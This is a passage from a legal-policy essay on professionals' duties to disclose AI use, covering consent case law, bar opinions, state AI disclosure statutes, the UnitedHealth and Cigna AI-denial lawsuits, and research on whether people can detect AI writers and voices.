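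Some courts have required professionals to disclose inexperience. A Connecticut appeals court held in *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005) that a reasonable patient would want to know that the dentist was using unfamiliar equipment in an office that wasn't ready for business. Wisconsin's supreme court reached a similar result in 1996 about a surgeon who had little experience of a difficult brain operation. Most courts, however, have refused to make doctors volunteer such facts, reasoning that only information about the procedure itself is material. Utah's court of appeals went furthest in *Nguyen v. IHC* (2012) by placing a duty to disclose on the hospital. Staff had moved a badly injured child using a portable ventilator that a company had brought in for a sales demonstration. The machine failed, and the child died soon afterwards. If other courts followed that case, a clinic could itself have to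 tell clients when it tries out an untested AI system.

The argument about money should apply for longer than the one about inexperience. A therapist who has used a drafting tool for a year is no longer inexperienced with it, but the clinic's savings grow with every reply the AI takes over.

Patients have more protection if they ask about AI, but it is limited. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke agrees that consent law does not require disclosure "in most cases", except when the patient directly asks about AI or when its role is material to a surgical or treatment decision. Cohen likewise thinks that a false denial could support a claim. However, a Pennsylvania court refused to apply consent law even to a surgeon who had answered a patient's direct question misleadingly about the surgeon's own experience, though it suggested that the patient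 could sue for fraud. This protection also depends on the client suspecting something and asking.

Gerke therefore proposes "proportionate transparency" as an ethical standard: the more AI influences a treatment decision, the more the doctor should explain. A sliding scale suits medicine, where AI may do anything from flagging a drug interaction to choosing the drug, but it is less useful to a regulator, who needs to know whether a doctor broke a rule. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still found it uncertain how consent law treats AI.

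Evidence about patients' views could settle what is material, but it is hard to use. Cohen cites a PwC survey in which more than 11,000 people across several countries said whether they would let a robot operate on them if studies showed it did better than a doctor. For minor surgery, willingness ranged from 36% in the UK to 73% in Nigeria. For major surgery, it fell to 27% in the UK. The questions did not cover software that advises a doctor or AI-written messages. Using patients' views to decide what doctors must disclose is also circular, because how much patients mind AI depends partly on how common they think it is, and that depends on whether doctors have been telling them.

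### Surgeons replaced without the patient's knowledge

The best precedents for a client who objects to substitution are cases in which someone other than the agreed surgeon operated. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient with kidney stones consulted Dr Pirozzi, a urologist, and signed a consent form that named him as the surgeon. Pirozzi's group practice did not tell patients that it assigned surgeons just before each operation. Two colleagues operated while Pirozzi was off duty, and complications followed.

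New Jersey's supreme court held that the patient could bring a claim for battery, meaning unlawful touching, against the two doctors who operated, because he had never consented to surgery by them. Pirozzi had instead breached his agreement to operate and his duty as a fiduciary. The court held that it is malpractice for the wrong surgeon to operate, just as it is to operate on the wrong part of the body.

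Later courts applied the principle to cases where someone else performed only part of an operation. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a Pennsylvania court allowed a battery claim where a colleague of the patient's chosen surgeon began a back operation and the surgeon took over midway. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's supreme court required a doctor to get the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant portions of an operation, if this increases the patient's risk of injury.

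Cohen says that anyone arguing that silence about AI breaches informed consent should compare the AI to a non-doctor who takes the doctor's place. Cohen finds this analogy strongest when the AI replaces the doctor completely or the doctor adopts its recommendations automatically. To test it, Cohen imagines a patient who goes to a famous diagnostician and unknowingly gets a junior colleague's diagnosis. That does seem wrong, though Cohen worries that the reader is really reacting to the likelihood of a worse diagnosis. When Cohen supposes that the junior colleague meets the usual standard of care, the sense that the patient was wronged doesn't clearly disappear.

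The analogy fits counselling better than medicine in one way. A client often tries two or three therapists before choosing one they can talk to, so the therapist's identity is a large part of what they are buying. But the analogy fits much worse when a client sues. Battery is the powerful claim in these cases because a patient can recover nominal damages without proving harm, but it requires physical contact, and a text message involves none. The client has to rely on the kind of claim made against Pirozzi, who promised to do the work and didn't. The New Jersey court warned that such a claim may fail without damages, so a client who received harmless replies from a machine might recover some of the fees and little else.

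The court in *Perna* also accepted that a group practice may explain in advance that any member might operate, and that a patient may agree to surgery by a supervised trainee. A clinic could similarly tell new clients whether a person or an AI will answer the message line.

### What lawyers must tell their clients

Lawyers work under rules of conduct that the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts as models and the states adapt. Model Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed and to consult the client about how to pursue the client's aims. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, but state bars and courts take it seriously.

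The committee did not require lawyers to mention every use of AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer has to tell the client in these situations:

- The client asks how the lawyer did the work or whether AI was involved, or the terms of engagement require disclosure.
- The lawyer wants to enter the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs and might reveal them to others. The client must give informed consent first, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.
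- The use of AI affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee.
- The AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as an assessment of how a trial is likely to end.

The last situation resembles Cohen's "outsized role", but the ABA treats disclosure as a duty where Cohen saw only a plausible claim. The committee reasoned that clients would want to know whether a lawyer is using independent judgement or deferring to a tool. The duty is easier to enforce than informed consent, because a bar can discipline a lawyer for not disclosing even if nobody was injured.

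Under the North Carolina State Bar's 2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1, a lawyer need not tell the client about using AI for ordinary tasks such as legal research. But a lawyer who hands substantive work to AI needs the client's consent in advance, because this is similar to outsourcing the work to a nonlawyer. The requirement resembles the rule that a patient must consent before one surgeon replaces another.

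Guidance since then has mostly concerned checking the AI's work. Texas issued Ethics Opinion 705 in February 2025. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) groups the opinion with the California and North Carolina guidance as covering client communication, confidentiality, supervision and billing as well as competence. The New York state bar's AI committee issued ethics guidance in 2026. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), the committee doubted that lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand but still told them to vet tools for reliability.

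### What lawyers must tell the court

A judge and the client who paid for a brief have different interests in it. Courts worry most about invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up, then vouched for them when the judge asked questions. By the time Williams wrote, a database had logged more than 2,200 similar incidents.

Courts have responded with disclosure rules and review rules. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires any brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". New York's court system adopted a policy in March 2026, in force since June 1, that permits AI and offers judges a model rule. Where a judge adopts the rule, anyone who files a document, including people without a lawyer, must "carefully review" the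 AI-assisted parts and make sure they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they have done so.

A notice to the court doesn't satisfy the lawyer's duty to inform the client, who may never read the brief. It also doesn't tell the client whether confidential facts went into the tool, whether the fee reflects the time saved, or who decided on the strategy. Nor does a client's consent to AI drafting excuse a lawyer who files a false citation. Many of a lawyer's uses of AI, such as drafting a settlement letter or predicting a verdict, never come before a judge, so the client is the only person who could receive a notice.

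The New York rule can stop a lawyer from misleading the judge even if the lawyer doesn't disclose using AI, because careful checking will show whether a citation is real. But a client who wanted a particular lawyer's judgement does not get it just because that lawyer checked the citations.

### California: a notice unless a professional has read the message

California's Medical Practice Act still does not require physicians to notify patients that they use AI, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Another state law, AB 3030, has required disclosure in some cases since January 2025.

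AGORA's text of *California Assembly Bill 3030* requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to add a disclaimer, and instructions for contacting a human, to any message about a patient's clinical information that generative AI has written. The disclaimer goes at the start of a letter or email, stays on display throughout an online chat, and comes at both the start and the end of a phone call. Clinical information means information about the patient's health, and messages about appointments and bills need no disclaimer. The clinic's client would therefore see one on the reply about a panic attack but not on the one about Thursday's session.

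The main exemption is for a message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". An earlier version of the bill, LegiScan's *CA AB3030*, covered tools that "generate responses for health care providers to communicate with patients", which describes version A of the clinic almost exactly. According to the Medical Board of California (2024), an amendment in the summer of 2024 then exempted reviewed messages. California's legislature therefore considered the therapist who reviews AI drafts and sends them under their own name, and decided that this therapist need not tell the client.

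AB 3030 may not cover a practice made up only of counsellors, even though a licensed counsellor counts as a provider who can review messages. The act takes its definition of "clinic" from the state's clinic-licensing law, which refers to medical, surgical, dental, optometric and podiatric care. A "group practice" under the act consists of physicians. Enforcement is available only against licensed facilities, licensed clinics and physicians.

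### Texas: a notice as well as review

Texas has two rules. Under the first, SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI in diagnosis only if they review all the records it generates and also tell patients they are using it, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* lists civil penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, depending partly on intent.

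The second rule is part of HB 149, the state's general AI act, and applies beyond diagnosis. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a provider must give notice if AI "is used in relation to health care service or treatment". The notice is due by the date of first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. It must be conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be provided through a hyperlink to a separate page, according to FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code § 552.051*.

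Any use of AI in relation to care triggers the duty to notify, but the required notice, borrowed from a rule for government agencies, says that the person "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system". A patient whose doctor uses AI to draft a letter isn't interacting with one. The Texas Medical Association describes the duty as applying where the patient interacts with the system, which would exempt background drafting. If the duty instead covers any use, the doctor must give a notice that isn't quite true. The notice is also due by the date of the first session, so a clinic that adopts AI this year can't meet the deadline for existing clients whose first session was in 2023.

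### Italy: all the intellectual professions

Italy has the most general rule. Article 13 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, applies to the "intellectual professions", which include lawyers, doctors, psychologists, accountants, engineers and architects. Professionals may use AI only for instrumental and supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell the client which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language, to protect the client's trust.

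Article 13 has no exemption for work that a human has reviewed and no list of high-risk subjects. An accountant who uses AI to sort receipts seems to owe the same information as a lawyer who uses it to draft a defence. Article 13 therefore goes well beyond the EU's Article 50, under which a reply that a human has properly reviewed and sent needs no notice. Professionals will struggle to be both simple and exhaustive about a dozen software products, some of which only recently gained AI features. They will probably hand over a standard form, which clients will probably sign without reading.

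Italy's limit on delegating work to AI may matter more than its notice requirement, because a client's consent does not allow a professional to let AI do most of the work. But the article doesn't define when AI use becomes predominant and has no penalty of its own, so its effect will depend on courts and professional disciplinary bodies.

### What counts as review

California's exemption and New York's rule both rely on someone reading carefully. Suppose a therapist at the clinic must approve 300 AI drafts a day. If a client's message has 100 words and the draft has 150, reading both takes about a minute at an ordinary speed. Reading all 300 pairs would take about five hours, not counting time to check clients' notes or edit the drafts. A therapist who approved them all in thirty minutes would have spent six seconds on each pair, too little time to read it.

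California's AB 3030 exempts an AI-generated clinical message from its disclaimer requirement only if a licensed provider has both read and reviewed it. A therapist who just clicks to approve each draft in a queue should not qualify, because a click doesn't show that the therapist did either. Every clinical message in the queue would then be missing its required disclaimer. The clinic's software probably records how long each draft stayed open and how many the therapist changed, which would be much better evidence than the therapist's word.

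Reading an AI's draft is not always enough to catch its errors. Williams distinguishes errors that are present in a draft, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission. A reviewer can find the first kind by checking the draft, but can find omissions only by redoing the work, because nothing in the text points to them. In counselling, the dangerous draft is often a warm and sensible reply that overlooks a hint of suicide in the client's message. A therapist who reads only the draft will approve it. The therapist should therefore read the client's message first and form some idea of an answer before looking at the AI's.

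Reviewers also tend to follow the system they are checking. Bonta, the legislator who wrote a later California bill, AB 1979, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model assisted them. The clinicians were making diagnoses rather than approving messages, but many evidently followed the model even though they had the training and the chance to disagree.

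AB 1979 shows how hard it is to write human review into law. In the April 2026 draft described by the Medical Board of California, no clinical decision could rest solely on AI output, and a professional had to exercise independent judgement in approving each decision. By July, the bill only required a clinic to take reasonable steps so that the professional "retains the ability to exercise" such judgement. Someone who approves 300 messages in half an hour still has that ability. A therapist whose employer counts approvals per hour has good reason to want protection when overriding an AI system. The governor signed AB 1979 but vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, which dealt with that protection, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

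Williams's account of reliance suggests a better test, which measures how often the reviewer accepts correct output and how often the reviewer catches wrong output. A clinic could measure the second by adding a few deliberately flawed drafts to the therapist's queue and counting how many the therapist stops. If most get through, the therapist is signing messages without effectively reviewing them. No regulator seems to require such a test, though it would cost little. The same question of whether review is effective arises for insurers whose doctors approve AI recommendations in bulk.

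### Versions A and B of the clinic

In version A, a therapist reads every draft before sending it. American consent law gives the client little claim to be told unless the client asks, and then the therapist must answer truthfully. The replaced-surgeon cases don't fit well either, since the chosen therapist still decides what to write. They fit better if the clinic lets another counsellor approve the drafts. A client who believes that their own therapist is answering is then close to Perna's position, even though any licensed reader, including one who has never met the client, would satisfy AB 3030.

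In California, a version A clinic that falls under AB 3030 doesn't need to give notice as long as a licensed provider actually reads and reviews the AI-generated messages. In Texas, HB 149 requires notice only if it is interpreted broadly, so a prudent therapist gives it at the first session. In Italy, the therapist must tell the client about the use of AI.

Version B, where AI sends the replies and a therapist checks a sample later, fails to meet disclosure duties almost everywhere unless clients get a notice. AB 3030 does not explicitly limit its exemption to messages that a provider reviewed before they were sent, but Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024) interprets it that way. That interpretation must be right, since later review cannot help a client who has already acted on the reply. Most messages in version B are also never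 reviewed.

A clean random sample gives the clinic some evidence that its replies are safe, but it doesn't rule out bad ones. If a therapist checks fifty replies and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad replies could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the sample size. On a line that sends 300 replies a day, that would be eighteen bad replies, and the sample wouldn't show which clients received them.

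Texas's notice requirement clearly applies to version B because the client is interacting with an AI system. Utah's rule for regulated occupations also seems to require notice when the AI gives advice about a panic attack. The consent claim is stronger too, because the AI is now doing the therapist's work and saving the clinic money, but a client who was not harmed would still struggle to recover anything.

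A notice may not be enough to make version B lawful. Illinois forbids version B outright. The July 2026 text of California's AB 1979 barred covered clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, but allowed reminders and similar messages. Responding to a client's panic attack with tailored advice looks like such a function. Italy requires the professional's own work to predominate, and it can hardly do so in a reply the therapist never saw.

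## When a human decision was promised or required

A client may have a right to a human professional even where no AI law applies. The business may have promised that a qualified person would do the work, or a statute may require one to make the decision. In either case, disclosing the use of AI doesn't by itself resolve the client's complaint that they didn't get the person they were due.

A client who sues over a broken promise has to prove what the business promised, that an AI system did the work instead, and what the client lost as a result. The business can be liable even if it misled no one, and an honest mistake is no defence.

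Customers often struggle to prove that they were promised a human decision, because most contracts describe a result and leave the method to the seller. A firm that agrees to prepare a tax return may generally give the job to any employee, subcontractor or program that can do it properly. American courts make an exception when the customer has a substantial interest in having a particular person do the work, such as a portrait commissioned from a named painter. The exception probably covers counselling but not bookkeeping. A customer doesn't need the exception if the contract states who will decide.

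### One sentence in UnitedHealth's policies

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* are patients, or the estates of patients, who had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to government-run Medicare. UnitedHealth refused to pay for care, such as a stay in a nursing facility, after serious illness or injury. Its policies stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive".

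The plaintiffs allege that a program called nH Predict made the decisions instead. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises their account, in which the program estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar patients, and UnitedHealth threatened to dismiss employees who departed from the estimate.

The judge dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for bad faith and unfair insurance practices, because the Medicare Act displaces state law on how these insurers decide coverage. The court could not have ruled on whether the denials were reasonable without regulating the same subject. The claim for breach of contract survived because the court only had to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with the company's own documents. So did a related claim for breach of the implied covenant of good faith, a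 term that courts read into contracts to stop one side from undermining what it promised the other. Without the wording of those documents, UnitedHealth would have escaped the lawsuit.

Optum, the company's health services arm, replies that nH Predict supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. No court has yet decided who is right.

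The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's discovery *Order* (2026), issued in March, suggests how a plaintiff might prove that AI replaced a human decision. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and of what its internal AI review board said about the tool. The order goes back to 2017, before the company used nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code, which seems sensible because the code would show what the program recommends but not whether a doctor felt free to disagree.

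The plaintiffs have two theories of loss. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they would not have paid as much had they known that software would replace the promised review. Alternatively, the plaintiffs want compensation for the harm the breach caused. The overpayment theory could cover members with very different medical histories because it doesn't depend on whether each denial was wrong.

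UnitedHealth wants to defend against the class action with the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices companies have filed with a regulator. In September 2026 a magistrate judge let the company add that defence, according to a docket entry of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies liability and notes that the court has not certified a class, meaning it has not yet allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other members.

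### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's plans said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna's doctors were involved, but the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx picked out treatments that didn't match preset criteria so that the doctors could reject claims in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

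Cigna argued that it had kept its word because doctors issued the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that even if the plan gave Cigna discretion to interpret its terms, Cigna could not interpret them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage, the court had to assume that the allegations were true. Cigna (2025) disputes them and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

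On this reasoning, a promise that a professional will decide means that the professional must consider the case as well as sign the result. The ruling doesn't specify how much consideration is enough. A doctor who spent two minutes on each file and agreed with the software 98% of the time would be much harder to judge. California's AB 3030 raises the same question by exempting AI messages that a clinician has reviewed.

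The plaintiffs' insurance fell under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, so they sued for breach of fiduciary duty rather than breach of contract. The judge said the court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims, but dismissed the plaintiffs' demand for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatment. A patient can thus have a good case that the wrong decision-maker refused their claim without showing that the claim should have been paid.

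Only two of the six named plaintiffs in the complaint that the judge considered remain. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of November 30, 2027.

### An arbitrator and a consultant

John LaPaglia lost to the video game company Valve in arbitration, a private hearing whose result courts normally enforce. The hearing took ten days in December 2024. Esports Legal News (2025) reports that the arbitrator had said he was eager to decide quickly because he had a trip to the Galápagos planned, and that he issued the award two weeks after the final briefs, on the day he was due to leave.

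In April 2025 LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by delegating the decision to AI. According to the petition, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the parties had agreed to put their disputes to "a neutral arbitrator".

As part of the petition's evidence, a law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written one paragraph of the award. Its answer listed awkward phrasing and redundancy as signs of AI. This is poor evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI writing and people in a hurry also write awkward, repetitive paragraphs. The promise was less definite than UnitedHealth's. Both sides presumably expected a human arbitrator, but the quoted phrase doesn't cover whether that person may draft with software.

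The court never reached these points. It dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than $75,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. The remedy LaPaglia wanted, setting the decision aside, would still suit many broken promises of a human decision, because someone else can then decide the matter properly and nobody has to calculate damages for the breach.

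Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government shows that a large customer may recover money without suing. The employment department had agreed to pay Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review an IT system used to penalise welfare recipients. After the report came out in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used a generative AI model.

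The refund doesn't establish a duty to disclose AI. The department had good reason to object to false references whether a person or AI produced them. If the references had been accurate, the department might never have learned about the AI, and to object it would have needed a contract term on who was to write the report.

### Laws that require a human to decide

Some legislatures have reserved certain decisions for qualified people, so those affected don't have to rely on a promise of human review. A California rule that predates the state's AI laws bars any "individual" other than a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional from refusing care as medically unnecessary. A program isn't an individual, but the judge in the Cigna case held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation. They alleged that the algorithm was refusing the requests and that a doctor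 could not oversee it in 1.2 seconds.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI in reviewing requests for care but prohibits the AI itself from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, taking into account the patient's own history and circumstances.

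SB 1120 is much weaker on notice. An insurer must describe its use of AI in its written review policies, which patients can ask to see. A refusal letter must give clinical reasons but doesn't have to mention that software picked out the claim. Patients therefore have no easy way to find out whether they got the human decision they have a right to. Enforcement depends largely on the state's regulators, who can inspect the tools.

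Other states strike the balance differently. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial personally and exercise independent judgement. Nebraska forbids insurers to rely on AI as the sole basis for refusing care and requires them to tell their members that they use AI in reviews. Arizona's rule gives patients a stronger guarantee about how the decision is made, but Nebraska's disclosure requirement makes them more likely to know what to ask about.

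Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation that makes such decisions must tell the people affected and explain the logic involved. Having a person approve the system's output may not be enough to avoid these rules. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a tool like nH Predict if the staff who used it almost always followed its estimate.

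Unlike a contract, a statute also protects people when an insurer rewrites its policies. UnitedHealth could change its policies to say that software decides, but the judge in the Cigna case observed that Californians can no longer accept such a term in exchange for a lower premium. This was one of the judge's reasons for holding that ERISA did not expressly displace the state's rule. The discount would appeal mainly to people who haven't yet had a claim refused, though some will think it paternalistic to deny it to a healthy 30-year-old who wants it.

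### How vague the promises are in practice

Most agreements about AI are far less precise than an insurance policy. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers who find work through online platforms. They interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 more and 145 clients, and asked the clients for any AI policies they had. They then showed these policies to another 100 freelancers, who each read one policy from each of five categories, ranging from a ban on AI to full automation, and said what it allowed.

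In the interviews, 16 of the 41 freelancers said they disclosed AI use only if the client asked, and five disclosed it routinely. In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose it without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Many freelancers did not consider their AI use a secret, and almost two-thirds believed that clients could usually spot AI from the work itself. Clients rated their own ability to do so only slightly above the midpoint of a five-point scale.

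Written policies did not always make clients' intentions clear. Freelancers tended to think restrictive policies allowed more AI use than the client intended, and the most permissive ones allowed less. Some policies banned AI but also permitted it for drafting or administration. Others called for "human judgment" or told people to avoid AI for "making final decisions", without saying which decisions were final. Clients generally considered emails to customers a major task, while freelancers considered them minor.

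If a client sued under one of these policies, the court would have to decide what its words meant when both sides accepted it. A freelancer who let AI write a customer email under a policy that allowed "minor tasks" would have a reasonable defence. The study also found that when a policy banned AI, clients expected freelancers to admit violations, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet. A ban alone may therefore make a breach harder to discover.

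The freelancers were not licensed professionals, and people's survey answers may differ from what they do with a real client. Therapists and lawyers have clearer duties and would probably disclose more. But their engagement letters can be just as vague. For example, a client can't tell from "Our team will handle your matter" who will write the advice.

### Discovering the breach, proving it and showing a loss

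Three plaintiffs in the Cigna case lost the right to sue over PxDx. A medical officer at the insurer testified that every PxDx denial came with a particular letter and that the three had not received one, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, did receive a letter mentioning PxDx, in 2016, but said he learned what it meant only from a news article in 2023. The judge dismissed two of his three claims as too late, which shows that a notice can bar some of a patient's claims even if the patient doesn't understand it. His fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depended on when he actually knew of the violation.

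A clinic's client would face the same obstacles with less help. Suppose the intake form promises messages from "a licensed counsellor". The clinic keeps that promise in version A if the therapist really considers each draft, but breaks it in versions B, C and D, where AI sends the replies itself. The messages may look identical to the client, and only the clinic has the logs. Few clients could afford to search for evidence as the UnitedHealth plaintiffs have.

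The loss may also be small. If the clinic charges $60 a month for the message line and a comparable AI service costs $15, the client has overpaid by $45 a month, or $540 a year. That is enough to claim in small-claims court but too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A client whose only harm is feeling betrayed may recover just a token sum, since contract law rarely compensates distress. Lawyers could combine many such claims in a class action, but only if the clients' contracts were similar enough.

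### A clause that would remove the doubt

Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, draw the lesson from the UnitedHealth case that a policy's wording should match how the insurer actually decides. A clinic running version A could write:

> A licensed counsellor will read every message you send about your health and decide what our reply says before we send it. We may use AI to draft the reply. AI may answer messages about appointments and bills by itself, and those replies will say so. We will keep a record of who approved each reply and show it to you if you ask. If we break this promise, we will tell you within 14 days and refund that month's fee.

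The clause requires the counsellor to read the client's message as well as the draft. The client can use the record to prove a breach, and the refund means they don't have to argue about how much they are owed for it. A clinic running version B can't honestly sign this clause. It would have to write that AI answers messages and a counsellor later checks a sample, and some clients would then go elsewhere.

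## What disclosure does to the people who receive it

Most disclosure laws are based on the assumptions that clients can't recognise a machine unaided, would care if they knew, and will take in a notice telling them. Researchers have tested all three, though mostly on paid online volunteers and seldom on people who needed help.

### Can people recognise a machine?

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested, with 284 participants, whether people could tell an AI system from a person. An interrogator exchanged messages with both side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time, so they did worse than if they had guessed at random. With a plainer instruction to pass as human, the same model was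 chosen only 36% of the time. Much of its success therefore came from having a character to play, which a business also provides when it gives its bot a name and a conversational style.

For *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Hatch, Goodman and colleagues asked 13 professionals, mostly psychologists, and ChatGPT to reply to the same short scenes from couple therapy. The professionals knew they were competing with a machine. A panel of 830 Americans then guessed who had written each reply. They recognised the therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the panel saw each reply on its own, and the researchers had used votes to pick the best ones. A client who exchanges fifty messages with Anna has more chances to notice something odd.

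People are better at recognizing AI systems that write long messages. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), humans identified the AI participants with high confidence, and the AI systems' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'. The systems' shorter messages looked much more like human ones, so a business that wants its bot to pass as human could start by asking it to be brief. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people mistook AI-written group discussions for human ones in 39% of cases.

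Recorded voices can be just as hard to judge. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played single sentences to groups of 50 British listeners. One group judged real voices to be human 81% of the time and generic AI voices 41% of the time. Another group heard the same real voices mixed with clones that the researchers had made from about four minutes of a person's speech. They judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time. The clones had apparently made listeners suspicious of real voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners correctly identified AI voices about 60% of the time.

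In a much smaller study of scam calls, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners told AI voices from human ones with 37.5% accuracy. That is worse than chance, but the recordings came from two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than people's ability to tell the difference.

Keeping up a spoken conversation is harder than reading out a sentence. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 2,968 judgements from 397 listeners. The most convincing system passed for human only 31% of the time, whereas real people did so 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well but had mechanical rhythm and weak emotional expression. The researchers had finished collecting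 judgements by mid-September 2025, so newer systems may already do much better. Listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, against 64.2% for those who knew it least. If that holds outside the study, phone agents will most often mislead the people who know least about AI.

The researchers had told all of these participants that they might meet a machine, so they were on the alert. A client who has met her therapist has no such reason for suspicion, so the tests probably overstate how often clients would notice. In other settings, almost everyone recognizes the machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted online with a campaign's chatbot. Afterwards 98–99% knew they had talked to an AI, even in the group that had seen no label. The chatbot's polished, fact-filled style probably gave it away, and regular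 participants in online studies may have come to expect chatbots in them.

This evidence is consistent with the European Commission's narrow reading of the exception for obvious AI. Whether people recognise an AI depends on the setting, the character it plays and how much they know about AI, and a provider can control only some of these factors.

### Does knowing change how people take the help?

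Researchers can separate the effect of a label from the quality of the help by showing everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated advice credited to a human, an AI or a human working with AI. They rated it more empathetic and more reliable when it was credited to a human alone. The differences were small, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary). The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand. A second study produced the same pattern.

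A human working with AI scored no better than AI alone. In version A of the clinic, where a therapist reads every draft, a therapist who volunteers that AI helped may therefore lose as much credit as a clinic that lets AI do everything, although the client is getting far more human attention. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* notes that some other experiments found people trusted a doctor supported by AI about as much as a doctor alone, while others found a loss of trust.

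Mentioning AI can also make patients less willing to book. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* tested this with 1,276 adults. Their average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 points when the description of a physician did not mention AI, 3.16 when the physician used AI for diagnosis, 3.15 for treatment and 3.32 for administration. The three kinds of use did not differ significantly. California's AB 3030 exempts messages about appointments and bills, but these participants were less willing to book even when the physician used AI for administration. Perhaps any mention of AI suggests that a practice is cutting corners.

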